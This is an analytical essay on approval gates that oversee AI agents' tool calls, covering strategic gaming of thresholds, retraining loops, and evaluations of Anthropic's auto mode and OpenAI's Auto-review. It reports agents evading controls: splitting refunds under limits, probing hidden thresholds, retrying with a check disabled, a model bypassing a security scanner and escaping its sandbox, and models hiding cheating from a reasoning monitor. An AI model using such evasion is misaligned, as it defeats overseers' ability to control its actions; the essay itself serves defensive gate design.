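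Whether the agent can influence the state of the environment depends on what counts as its decision. If the decision is a single tool call, backups that already exist aren't an effect of it. But Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision can also represent the choice of a whole policy, which sets what the agent does in every situation. Earlier actions then count too, and the agent may have made those backups an hour ago or moved live records into a folder called "test". A gate that checks each call separately would treat the folder's name as something the agent hadn't influenced. To prevent this, the harness has to record which parts of the environment the agent has changed during the session.

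Credentials are harder for the model to change because someone else issues them. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) bases its strictest prohibitions only on attributes that a trusted system vouches for, not on those a requester can manipulate. *AIRGuard* (2026) accepts a permission only from a trusted issuer, so a web page or a tool's output can't create one. But an agent may still find a credential that it couldn't forge. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, and Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that began searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error. A credential can also make an action look more legitimate than it is. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* warns that if an agent borrows a shared administrator account, the log shows an administrator granting access but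 not who wanted it.

The agent can't change what the user typed, provided the harness keeps the original. But it can influence what the user types next, for instance by asking "Shall I tidy up the old records?" and treating a yes as permission to delete them. Anthropic found that when one agent delegates work to another, its instruction appears to the second agent's judge as the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. Biometric Update points out that a confirmation is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself. For risky requests, it suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

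A judge can misread even words that the user really wrote. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) limits the damage from such errors by letting a model's interpretation of the user's intent reduce the agent's permissions but never expand them.

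The ranking measures only how much the agent can influence each input, so an input near the bottom may still be untrustworthy. For example, the support agent can't change a customer's message, but the customer who wrote it may be a thief.

### An outsider, a habit or a plan

An attacker can influence the gate's inputs through a prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its privileges for them. Excluding the injected text from the gate's inputs solves only part of the problem. *CAGE* (2026) explains that if a gate reads only validated records, its verdict on a given action doesn't depend on the text. But the text can still make the agent request a different action, which the gate may also allow. On the diagram, the attack adds an arrow into the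 agent's decision and leaves every later arrow in place.

Researchers have repeatedly steered agents with planted text, which is strong evidence for this kind of influence. Gates that use a language model as the judge also have weaknesses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and programs testing OpenAI's gate found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

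Training can have a similar effect without an attacker. Suppose an agent can request the same action in two forms, and the gate stops form A half the time but never stops form B. The agent starts by using B for 10% of its requests. Each round of training reweights the two forms by how often each led to a finished task, which doubles the ratio of B to A. After five rounds, the agent uses B for 78% of its requests. The actions are no safer, and the model doesn't need to know that the gate exists for this to happen.

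Trębacz and colleagues argue that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. They build such agents and the argument is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect. They do monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and their system ends a run after repeated refusals. Agents have also tried to get around controls when nobody had attacked them. A Biometric Update article describes a test agent that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned a deadline, it tried to grant the access directly. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent's software release failed a check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

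Such cases could reflect a habit formed in training, but they could equally be ordinary problem-solving in an unfamiliar situation. To tell which, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without a gate and compare their requests. The gate's refusals can shape the model only if the gate, or something like it, was present during training. A model trained without one might still have a general habit of working around obstacles.

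The clearest evidence of deliberate influence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work for long periods without supervision. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model, which found a workaround and wrote, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to circumvent the scanner. In another, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it for limited use after adding a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions.

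OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember made them behave better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the safeguards but thought a model's willingness to break its restrictions to finish a task was a deeper fault. The scanner case supports his reading, because the model explained how it was getting around the control, so it hadn't forgotten it.

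In both cases the model was trying to finish its assigned task, and in the scanner case it was open about what it was doing, so these cases aren't evidence that the model had a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal would be harder to catch. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their gate offers no protection against such a model, because the model could make requests that look harmless or take actions the gate doesn't monitor.

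These sources of influence need different responses. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions helps against an outsider but not against a habit. A habit forms over many repetitions, so a developer can look for it by comparing the agent's requests before and after training. A model that reasons about the gate may try something new after only one refusal, and it can prepare the environment several steps ahead. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up at the sandbox that the new one escaped, so a gate's good record with one model is weak evidence that it will work with the next.

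## What happens to a learned threshold when the model adapts to it?

A threshold fitted to past refunds works only if future refunds resemble them, and they may not if the agent adapts to the gate. Much of what is known about the effects of such adaptation comes from studies of people who face similar rules, including loan applicants, spammers and officials who award public contracts.

### Splitting a $1,200 refund

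*Strategic Classification* treats the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can change a case before Jury judges it, at a cost that depends on the change. Contestant makes the change if

gain from being accepted > cost of the cheapest change that gets the case accepted

Jury does well only if its verdict is right for the original case, so the best rule is the one that is most accurate after Contestant has responded. That may not be the rule that best fits the original data.

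Whoever sets the threshold can allow for gaming that has a downside for the agent. Suppose a shop wants a person to review every refund of $500 or more. The agent can avoid a review only by paying the customer less than she is owed, and it will accept a shortfall of up to $50 to do so. With the limit at $500, it would cut a $540 refund to $499. With the limit at $450, avoiding review of a refund of $500 or more would take a shortfall of over $50, so the agent submits the full amount and the reviewer sees it.

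Refunds between $450 and $499 now get reviewed or cut, even though they never needed a review. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this burden the "cost of strategy". In its example, Jury wants to accept everyone who scores at least 50 but has to raise the cutoff to 52 because people can manipulate their scores. People who score 50 or 51 must then make extra effort, although they were already qualified.

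An agent can stay under an approval threshold far more easily by splitting a refund than by reducing it. Suppose the gate requires approval for refunds of $500 or more, and the agent issues a $1,200 refund as three payments of $400. The customer gets the same money, and the agent only has to make two more tool calls.

Lowering the limit makes the agent split the refund into more pieces. Splitting a refund of R dollars under a limit of τ dollars takes R/τ extra calls, rounded down. Suppose the agent will split a refund if doing so takes fewer than 200 extra calls.

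| Approval needed from | How the agent can avoid it | Extra calls | Does an honest $38 refund need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3 payments of $400 | 2 | No |
| $100 | 13 payments of about $92 | 12 | No |
| $30 | 41 payments of about $29 | 40 | Yes |
| $6 | 201 payments of about $6 | 200 | Yes |

Splitting a refund into smaller payments stops being worthwhile only when the limit falls to $6, and at that limit the gate also stops nearly every honest refund. If extra calls carry no penalty for the agent, no limit on single payments will deter splitting unless it requires approval for every refund.

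*Strategic Classification* proves a more general version of this for a large class of cost functions, which measure what Contestant loses by changing a case. If Contestant can turn one case into another without loss, Jury gains nothing by treating them differently, so the rule might as well depend only on what Contestant can't change without loss. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the malware link defeats the message's purpose. With refunds, the total the customer receives is what can't be changed without loss, which is the reason to limit totals as well as single payments.

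The researchers tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right. But they also proved that, for arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable, even if whoever sets the rule knows the right verdict for every case.

Training can make an AI agent behave as Contestant does even if the agent doesn't calculate costs and gains, as with the agent that drifted towards whichever form of request the gate never stopped.

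### Contracts just below the limit

Public officials also adapt to thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts valued below new thresholds. Contract values bunched just below the thresholds for construction and services, and to a lesser degree for goods.

Economists estimate bunching by comparing the number of contracts near a threshold with the number they would expect from the surrounding values. In an invented example, they expect 100 contracts in each $10,000 band but find 140 just below the threshold and 60 just above, so about 40 contracts have probably moved down. Palguta and Pertold studied new thresholds, which makes an innocent explanation less likely because officials had no obvious earlier reason to favour those values.

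Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found substantial manipulation around a threshold in Colombia, where officials either reduced a contract's value or split the contract into several smaller ones. An agent does the first when it cuts a $540 refund to $499, and the second when it issues three payments of $400.

These studies are good evidence that people game a limit when the procedure below it is lighter. They are weaker evidence about how often an AI agent would do the same, because an official may want to favour a particular firm or avoid months of paperwork, and an agent has neither motive.

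A shop can check its logs for refunds bunched just below $500. This would probably find refunds that the agent had cut to $499, but it would miss a refund split into three payments of $400. To find split refunds, the shop has to group payments by customer or by order.

### Refitting the limit every month

A shop that notices the split refunds will probably refit its limit to the new records. The agent may then adapt again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop in general. A prediction is performative, in the paper's sense, if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

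If θ is the model, or in this case the limit, each refit follows the rule

θ next month = the limit that best fits the records produced under θ this month

A limit is stable if refitting it to the records it produces gives the same limit again. Whether repeated refitting reaches a stable limit depends mainly on how much the records change when the limit changes. Suppose that each $100 increase in the limit changes the agent's behaviour enough to raise the best-fitting limit by $40, and that the new limit is $300 plus 0.4 times the old one. Starting from $1,000, the shop gets $700, then $580, then $532, and the limit settles at $500. Now suppose each $100 increase lowers the best-fitting limit by $120, and the new limit is $1,100 minus 1.2 times the old one. A limit of $500 would still be stable, but if the shop starts at $600, it gets $380, then $644, then $327, moving further from $500 each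 time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. They also showed that retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, although always predicting ½ would give a lower loss.

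*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly to the model, whereas strategic classification derives their response from what they want. An agent that splits refunds doesn't respond smoothly. If approval starts at $400.01, the agent can issue $1,200 as three payments of $400, but if approval starts at $400, it needs four payments of $300. A one-cent change in the limit changes every payment by $100. These jumps may partly average out across refunds of different sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence here.

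Suppose that each month the agent issues ten bad refunds of $1,200, and honest refunds are all below $100. At the end of the month, the shop finds the bad refunds and sets the highest limit that would have stopped them.

| Month | Limit | How the agent splits each bad refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 3 payments of $400 |
| 2 | $400 | 4 payments of $300 |
| 3 | $300 | 5 payments of $240 |
| 11 | $100 | 13 payments of about $92 |

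By month 11, the bad payments are the same size as some of the honest refunds. Lowering the limit further would stop honest refunds too, and at some point that costs the shop more than it saves.

If the shop then drops the limit because it no longer stops anything, the agent has no reason to split refunds and goes back to single payments of $1,200. The next refit brings the limit back, and the cycle repeats. If the shop keeps the limit, next month's records will look like this month's, so the limit will stay the same even though it stops none of the bad refunds.

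Perdomo and colleagues give a milder example in which the stable model is accurate but not the best. A coin's bias depends partly on the published forecast. Retraining settles on forecasts that match the coin's true chances, but slightly exaggerated forecasts do better because they make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. With one choice of numbers, the average squared error is 0.188 for the stable forecast and 0.183 for the best one.

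They also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, the distance between the stable and the best models is at most proportional to ε. So if the agent barely responds to the gate, refitting gives nearly the best limit. If it responds strongly, the shop has to anticipate the response, as Jury does, instead of just refitting to it.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability result to a broad family of algorithms that learn as data arrives, and it doesn't require the response to be weak. The algorithms only have to keep their total loss close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This makes endless cycling less of a worry, but a shop's limit could still settle at a level that stops nothing.

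Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers more reason for optimism. He assumes that the expected outcome is s + bf, where f is the current prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model. If each refit adds a penalty of strength δ for large predictions, the next prediction is

(s + bf) / (1 + δ)

Suppose s is 1 and b is 2, so the model's influence is strong. Without a penalty, predictions starting from 0 go to 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 4, they go to 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and approach one third. Hardt proved that the predictions converge whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ.

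The result is a third of the stable signal, so a gate can't compare it directly with a break-even probability. But two refits are enough to correct it. The prediction rose by 0.2 and then by 0.08, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives b = 2, and the shop can then calculate that s is 1. If b differs between kinds of action, the penalty shrinks their scores by different amounts and can put them in the wrong order, so the shop has to correct each kind separately.

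Hardt's result helps only if the gate has an input whose connection to danger stays stable as the agent adapts. Payment size doesn't qualify, because a $400 payment indicates a different level of danger once the agent has started splitting refunds. A better input is probably whether the refund goes back to the card that paid for the order, because the agent can't change that without changing where the money goes.

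### What an agent can learn from verdicts

*Strategic Classification* warns that keeping a rule like the shop's limit secret is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses a version of the game in which Contestant has to estimate a hidden rule from samples.

A fixed limit on refunds is easy to find. If it lies between $0 and $1,000, an agent that always tries the midpoint of the remaining range can locate it to within $1 in ten requests. An agent can also learn the limit without deliberately testing it, since a support agent may issue hundreds of ordinary refunds in a week and see which ones are held for approval. Keeping the limit secret can also encourage the behaviour that secrecy is meant to prevent. An agent that wrongly guesses the limit is $300 may split a $350 refund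 that would have passed.

Drawing a new limit at random for each refund doesn't help much either. If the limit is always between $300 and $700, the agent only has to keep every payment below $300. Random reviews are more useful. Suppose the gate also sends a random 5% of refunds below $500 to a person. The more payments the agent splits a refund into, the more likely the person is to see at least one of them. The chance is 14% with three payments and 49% with 13. The reviewer may see nothing wrong with a single $400 payment, though, so the request should show what else the customer has received.

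An AI system can learn more from verdicts than where a limit lies. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that repeatedly change themselves. In each round, a proposer suggests changes, and a gate tests them on a fixed set of tasks and keeps one if the evidence is strong enough. The proposer never sees the scores, only which change the gate accepted, if any. They proved that if a gate compares a test statistic with a threshold that is too loose for the number of attempts, a proposer can make it accept a useless change with probability approaching 1.

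The proposer can simply keep trying. If each useless change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, at least one of 3,000 will pass with 95% probability. The gate can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence as attempts accumulate, but the proposer can also use the earlier verdicts:

1. It submits a change with a small real improvement and a random quirk. The quirk makes no difference on average, but it may help or hurt on the gate's particular test tasks.
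2. It makes the improvement just large enough that the change passes only if the quirk happens to help.
3. It keeps the quirks from the changes that passed.
4. It submits all these quirks together, with no further improvement.

If the proposer combines *P* quirks that each helped by at least *a* standard deviations, their combined effect is at least *a*√*P* standard deviations. With 25 quirks that each helped by one standard deviation, the useless change looks five standard deviations better than the current system, which would happen by chance alone about once in 3.5 million tries. Every earlier acceptance was correct, but the proposer learned from them which quirks suited the test.

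This proof matters when the shop updates its threshold. If the shop tests each new version on the same 299 dangerous calls and keeps adjusting until one passes, it is doing what the proposer does in the proof. The proof doesn't apply to individual tool calls, because an approval gate doesn't test a refund on a fixed set of tasks.

To address this, Sun and colleagues give the proposer only the verdict and count every sequence of verdicts it might have seen. The gate divides its total allowance for error among all the comparisons that could follow. With a total allowance of 5% and eight candidates per round, each comparison in the first round gets an allowance of 1 in 640. By round 100, after three acceptances, the allowance is about 4 in 10^16. Still, by their formula, the smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect is then only about 2.2 times as large as in the first round.

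In a test of this, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land by forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same test examples. The table gives totals or averages for 30 runs with 2,000 test examples.

| How the gate chose | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Average final improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Correction for the number of tests only | 0 | 2.4 points |
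| Correction for all possible verdict histories | 0 | 7.0 points |

About 19% of the changes accepted by the first gate didn't help. Both corrections prevented this, so the experiment isn't evidence that an ordinary proposer exploits its verdict history in the way the proof allows. The more elaborate method's main benefit was that it blocked less real progress. With 10,000 test examples, that advantage was small, 7.2 points against 6.9.

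An agent that receives only a verdict has a harder time doing its work. After a refusal without a reason, it doesn't know whether to use another card, ask the customer for an order number or give up, and it may try variations until one passes. But giving a reason reveals more about the gate. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, point out that a proposer can learn to predict a gate from reviewers' comments as well as from its verdicts. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues measured how much reasons help an agent with its task, so how much to explain is a matter of judgement.

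Whether the harness should tell the agent why an action needs approval depends on what the agent can do with the reason. If the harness reports that the card did not pay for the order, the agent can send the refund to the card that did, which is safer. If it reports that refunds of $500 or more need approval, the agent can split the refund into smaller ones that avoid approval. A sensible policy is to give a reason when the agent can satisfy it only by making the action safer, and to withhold limits that the agent can evade. The shop's staff can still see the full reason in the log.

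### When the verdict enters the reward

The pressure to adapt is stronger if the developer trains the agent on tasks that include the gate. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses k points for each refusal. If it requests a $1,200 refund in one payment, the reviewer approves it 60% of the time, and the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4k. If it splits the refund into smaller payments, they always go through and it earns 1 point.

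Without a penalty for refused requests, splitting earns 0.4 points more than asking. With a 1-point penalty, splitting earns 0.8 points more. The developer may have added the penalty to teach the agent to respect the gate, and it will discourage dangerous requests that the agent can't disguise. But it also doubles the advantage of disguising the rest. Full credit for asking would remove that advantage, though the agent might then ask too often.

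Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a coding model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and still often cheated. Their monitor read the model's reasoning, whereas an approval gate checks its actions, but in both cases the penalty depends on what the overseer detects.

A gate that decides which changes to accept can weaken safeguards even if nobody retrains the model. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose written instructions changed over many rounds while the model stayed the same. An acceptance gate compared each new version of the instructions with the old one on a batch of tasks. In one simulated environment, the agent's notes contained another user's login details, and four overlapping rules were meant to keep the agent from using them. In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting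 one rule at a time and recorded whether the gate allowed it.

Deleting one rule did almost no visible harm as long as another still worked, so the gate's decisions depended almost entirely on task success. The agent ended up unprotected in five of six runs when the gate accepted any higher score, but in none of six when it required a statistically significant improvement.

The statistical gate was much less protective when the safeguards made the agent slower. In another environment, the agent had to clean up a simulated service in very few steps. One model completed all of the harmless tasks without safeguards, but only 30% with all four. Deleting safeguards was therefore a real improvement by the gate's measure, and the gate left the agent unprotected in seven of 12 runs. More data could make this worse. At one setting, the gate kept all six agents protected when it tested each change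 on 20 tasks, but none when it used 40, because the larger batch made the benefit of deleting a safeguard easier to detect.

Checking for harm as well didn't fully solve the problem. One gate examined every harmful outcome in its batches and still accepted three deletions. The resulting agent misused the login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% when the researchers switched it to a weaker model that followed the remaining rules less reliably.

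So and colleagues chose most of the deletions themselves, so their results measure what the gates would let through, not how often an agent would propose it. They also didn't train a model against an approval gate. But the same selection could occur if a developer keeps whichever version of an agent finishes the most tasks. A version that asks for approval less often will tend to score higher, and the developer won't notice the problem unless the tests include actions that should have been stopped. In So and colleagues' experiments, preventing the agent from editing its safety rules preserved the overlapping protection.

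### Every automated gate fails on something

Better data and a better threshold can reduce a gate's errors, but Moser and colleagues proved that errors can't be eliminated in one general setting, again involving a system that improves itself. A program proposes a replacement for itself, and an automated gate must accept the replacement if it is better and reject it otherwise. The gate must always reach a decision, and the programs may run for any length of time.

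The proof constructs a replacement that defeats the gate:

1. Suppose a perfect gate exists, and the current program fails at its task.
2. Write a replacement that runs the gate on the replacement's own code. A classical theorem guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.
3. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement fails at the task. If the gate rejects it, the replacement succeeds.
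4. Either way the verdict is wrong, so the gate wasn't perfect.

Adding randomness doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict on any candidate at most a third of the time. Another program could work through every sequence of coin flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the proof rules out.

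Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. If the gate has a memory of earlier requests, there is a bad candidate for each state of that memory. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

An ordinary refund isn't a program and can't run the gate, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gate that judges refunds perfectly. The theorem is more relevant when the agent asks to run a script it has written, because a script can do different things depending on what it finds. Even then, the theorem shows only that the gate must be wrong about some script, and that could be as few as one in a million.

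A time limit avoids the contradiction. If the gate runs every candidate for a fixed number of steps and judges only what happens in that time, a candidate can't run the whole gate inside itself and still finish. The gate can then be perfect by its own limited measure, but that measure may diverge from the real goal. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each make one slow task fast but leave the program unable to solve another. With ten tasks, five such updates raise the number solved within the time limit from zero to five, but reduce the number the program would eventually solve from ten to five.

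The other option is to reject whatever the gate can't verify. Moser and colleagues discuss gates that accept an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but it also rejects infinitely many good ones.

An approval gate can let a tool call run only if the harness has verified specific facts that make it safe, though it can't demand a mathematical proof for every call. For example, the harness can confirm that a call only looks up a record, or that it deletes a draft the agent created in the same session. Suppose the harness can verify 9,300 of the support agent's 10,000 weekly calls, and all 50 dangerous calls are among the other 700. If the verified facts are right, the gate stops all 50, along with 650 harmless calls. Having a person review all 700 at $2 each would cost $1,400 a week. A reviewer who catches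 17% of dangerous calls would still approve more than 40 of the 50, so when an unverified call could cause a large loss, it is often safer to refuse it than to ask.

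## How well do the gates now in use work?

The two best-documented approval gates in use are Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex. In both, a language model reads part of the session and judges whether a request should run, rather than applying a threshold fitted to action metadata. Their results show how much an error rate depends on the actions tested and which facts help the model judge a request, both of which would matter for a fitted gate too. The results can't settle whether a fitted threshold would make fewer errors or keep working once an agent adapted to it.

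No published study appears to have fitted a gate to metadata alone and then tested it against an agent that adapts. *Trust No Tool* fitted a threshold to a language model's score instead, and kept it fixed for the test. Kang and colleagues calculate reversibility from weights that people assigned. A call scores highest if another call exactly reverses it, lower if another call only compensates for it, and 0 if it has an effect outside the system. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses reversibility classes that developers declare. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines fixed checks with a model's probability judgements, and leaves choosing thresholds from separate test records to future work.

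Auto mode and Auto-review include some handwritten metadata rules. These rules determine which calls the judge reads, based on the type of tool and where it acts.

### Auto mode's tiers

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model decides for the user. Most calls don't reach it, because Anthropic sorts them into three tiers.

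- **Tier 1** covers calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and calls that match the user's own "always allow" rules. They run at once. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because the most dangerous calls would otherwise skip the judge. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is incomplete.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. They also run at once, on the grounds that a developer can review them through version control, the software that records each change to the code.
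- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the machine. These calls go to the judge.

The judge has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. A firm can change these rules, add exceptions and list the systems it trusts. Anthropic's default list of trusted systems includes only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to it, so the judge blocks pushes to the firm's other repositories until someone adds them.

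In the first stage, the judge is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags a call, the same model checks the call again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on its own data.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
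| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the number of dangerous calls that get through. Whether it is worth using depends on how rare dangerous calls are. If 50 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the second pass lets about 806 more harmless calls run and about five more dangerous ones, so it is worth using if one extra dangerous call does less harm than 155 needless blocks. If only five of the 10,000 are dangerous, that threshold rises to about 1,560 needless blocks.

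Auto mode also returns control to the user after 20 refusals in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 calls on average at the first pass's error rate, and after 5,000 with both passes.

The 6.6% figure probably overstates how well the first pass works, because Anthropic tuned that pass on its real overeager cases. The 17% figure is more informative, though it is based on only 52 examples.

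### Why the judge misreads consent

Anthropic hides the agent's prose and tool results from the judge, which did worse when it could see them. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages, so that the judge saw only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Similarly, a gate that reads only metadata would have information about what the agent is trying to do, but not what the user wanted. *Think Before You Act*, which checks whether calls follow the business's policy, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Of 101 incorrect data-changing calls in one labelled set, 42 passed every check because they were wrong only in relation to the user's request. No threshold on the check results would catch these 42 without also stopping every other call that passes all the checks.

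Adding the user's messages gives the judge something new to misread, so most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. A long session contains many phrases that look like agreement. For example, the judge may treat a user's approval of a similar action an hour earlier as standing permission. It finds a phrase related to the action but doesn't check whether the phrase covers everything the action would affect.

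Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. This is unsurprising, because a stricter reading of consent also blocks more actions that users did request.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent measurement of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. It blocked some of the calls when the instruction was instead in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Auto mode is designed to defer to the user, but this leaves the user's own mistakes unchecked. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders. The judge is supposed to refuse these actions even if the user asks for them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command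 personally.

### Auto-review and the sandbox

Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. These include requests to reach a website, edit a file outside the permitted folders, run a command with wider permissions, or use an outside tool whose annotations mark it as needing approval. Auto-review therefore depends partly on the tool annotations described earlier.

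Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

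Those figures measure convenience, not whether the decisions were right. All seven refused actions might have been harmless, and some of the 713 approved ones might have been dangerous. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is not a demanding test.

To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases, because dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be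 right, but OpenAI is judging its own product, and its post doesn't give the number of cases.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could therefore see that the agent got a job's name from a database query, which Anthropic's judge can't. But hostile text in a tool result can also reach OpenAI's reviewer. The published rates can't show which choice is better, because the two companies used different models, test cases and definitions of danger.

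Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a safeguard against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot took place. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning as well.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests of four kinds: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they could match and how important the affected system is.

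For each request, the researchers listed in advance the targets the agent was allowed to act on. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", it may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another Claude model used the lists to label each action as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

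| Actions | Dangerous ones allowed | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the judge read | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the judge | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Ji and colleagues' 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% come from tests of different dangers. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and each was noticeable enough that a person refused or flagged it. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted every wrong one, including those a busy user would never notice. They say neither of their rates is directly comparable with the 17%.

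The same judge can have very different miss rates depending on the mix of obvious and subtle dangers. Suppose it misses 10% of obvious dangers and 75% of subtle ones. If one danger in ten is subtle, it misses 16.5% overall. If all of them are subtle, it misses 75%. A firm therefore has to know its own mix to predict its miss rate, and a threshold fitted to one mix would give a different miss rate on another.

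The judge also had no record of who owned job-dev-4812-s. The command to cancel it looks like what the user asked for, and only a list of jobs and their owners would show otherwise. That list appears in the tool results, which Anthropic withholds from the judge. The harness could look up the owner and give the judge only that information.

Without it, the judge seems to have relied on how risky a command looked. It missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks at each level, but commands with many targets also look risky, while a command that names one wrong job looks routine. On important systems, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions (74.7% instead of 88.1%) but blocked more harmless ones (34.8% instead of 9.2%). This is roughly the effect of lowering the threshold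 for blocking, which makes the judge stricter without making it much better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

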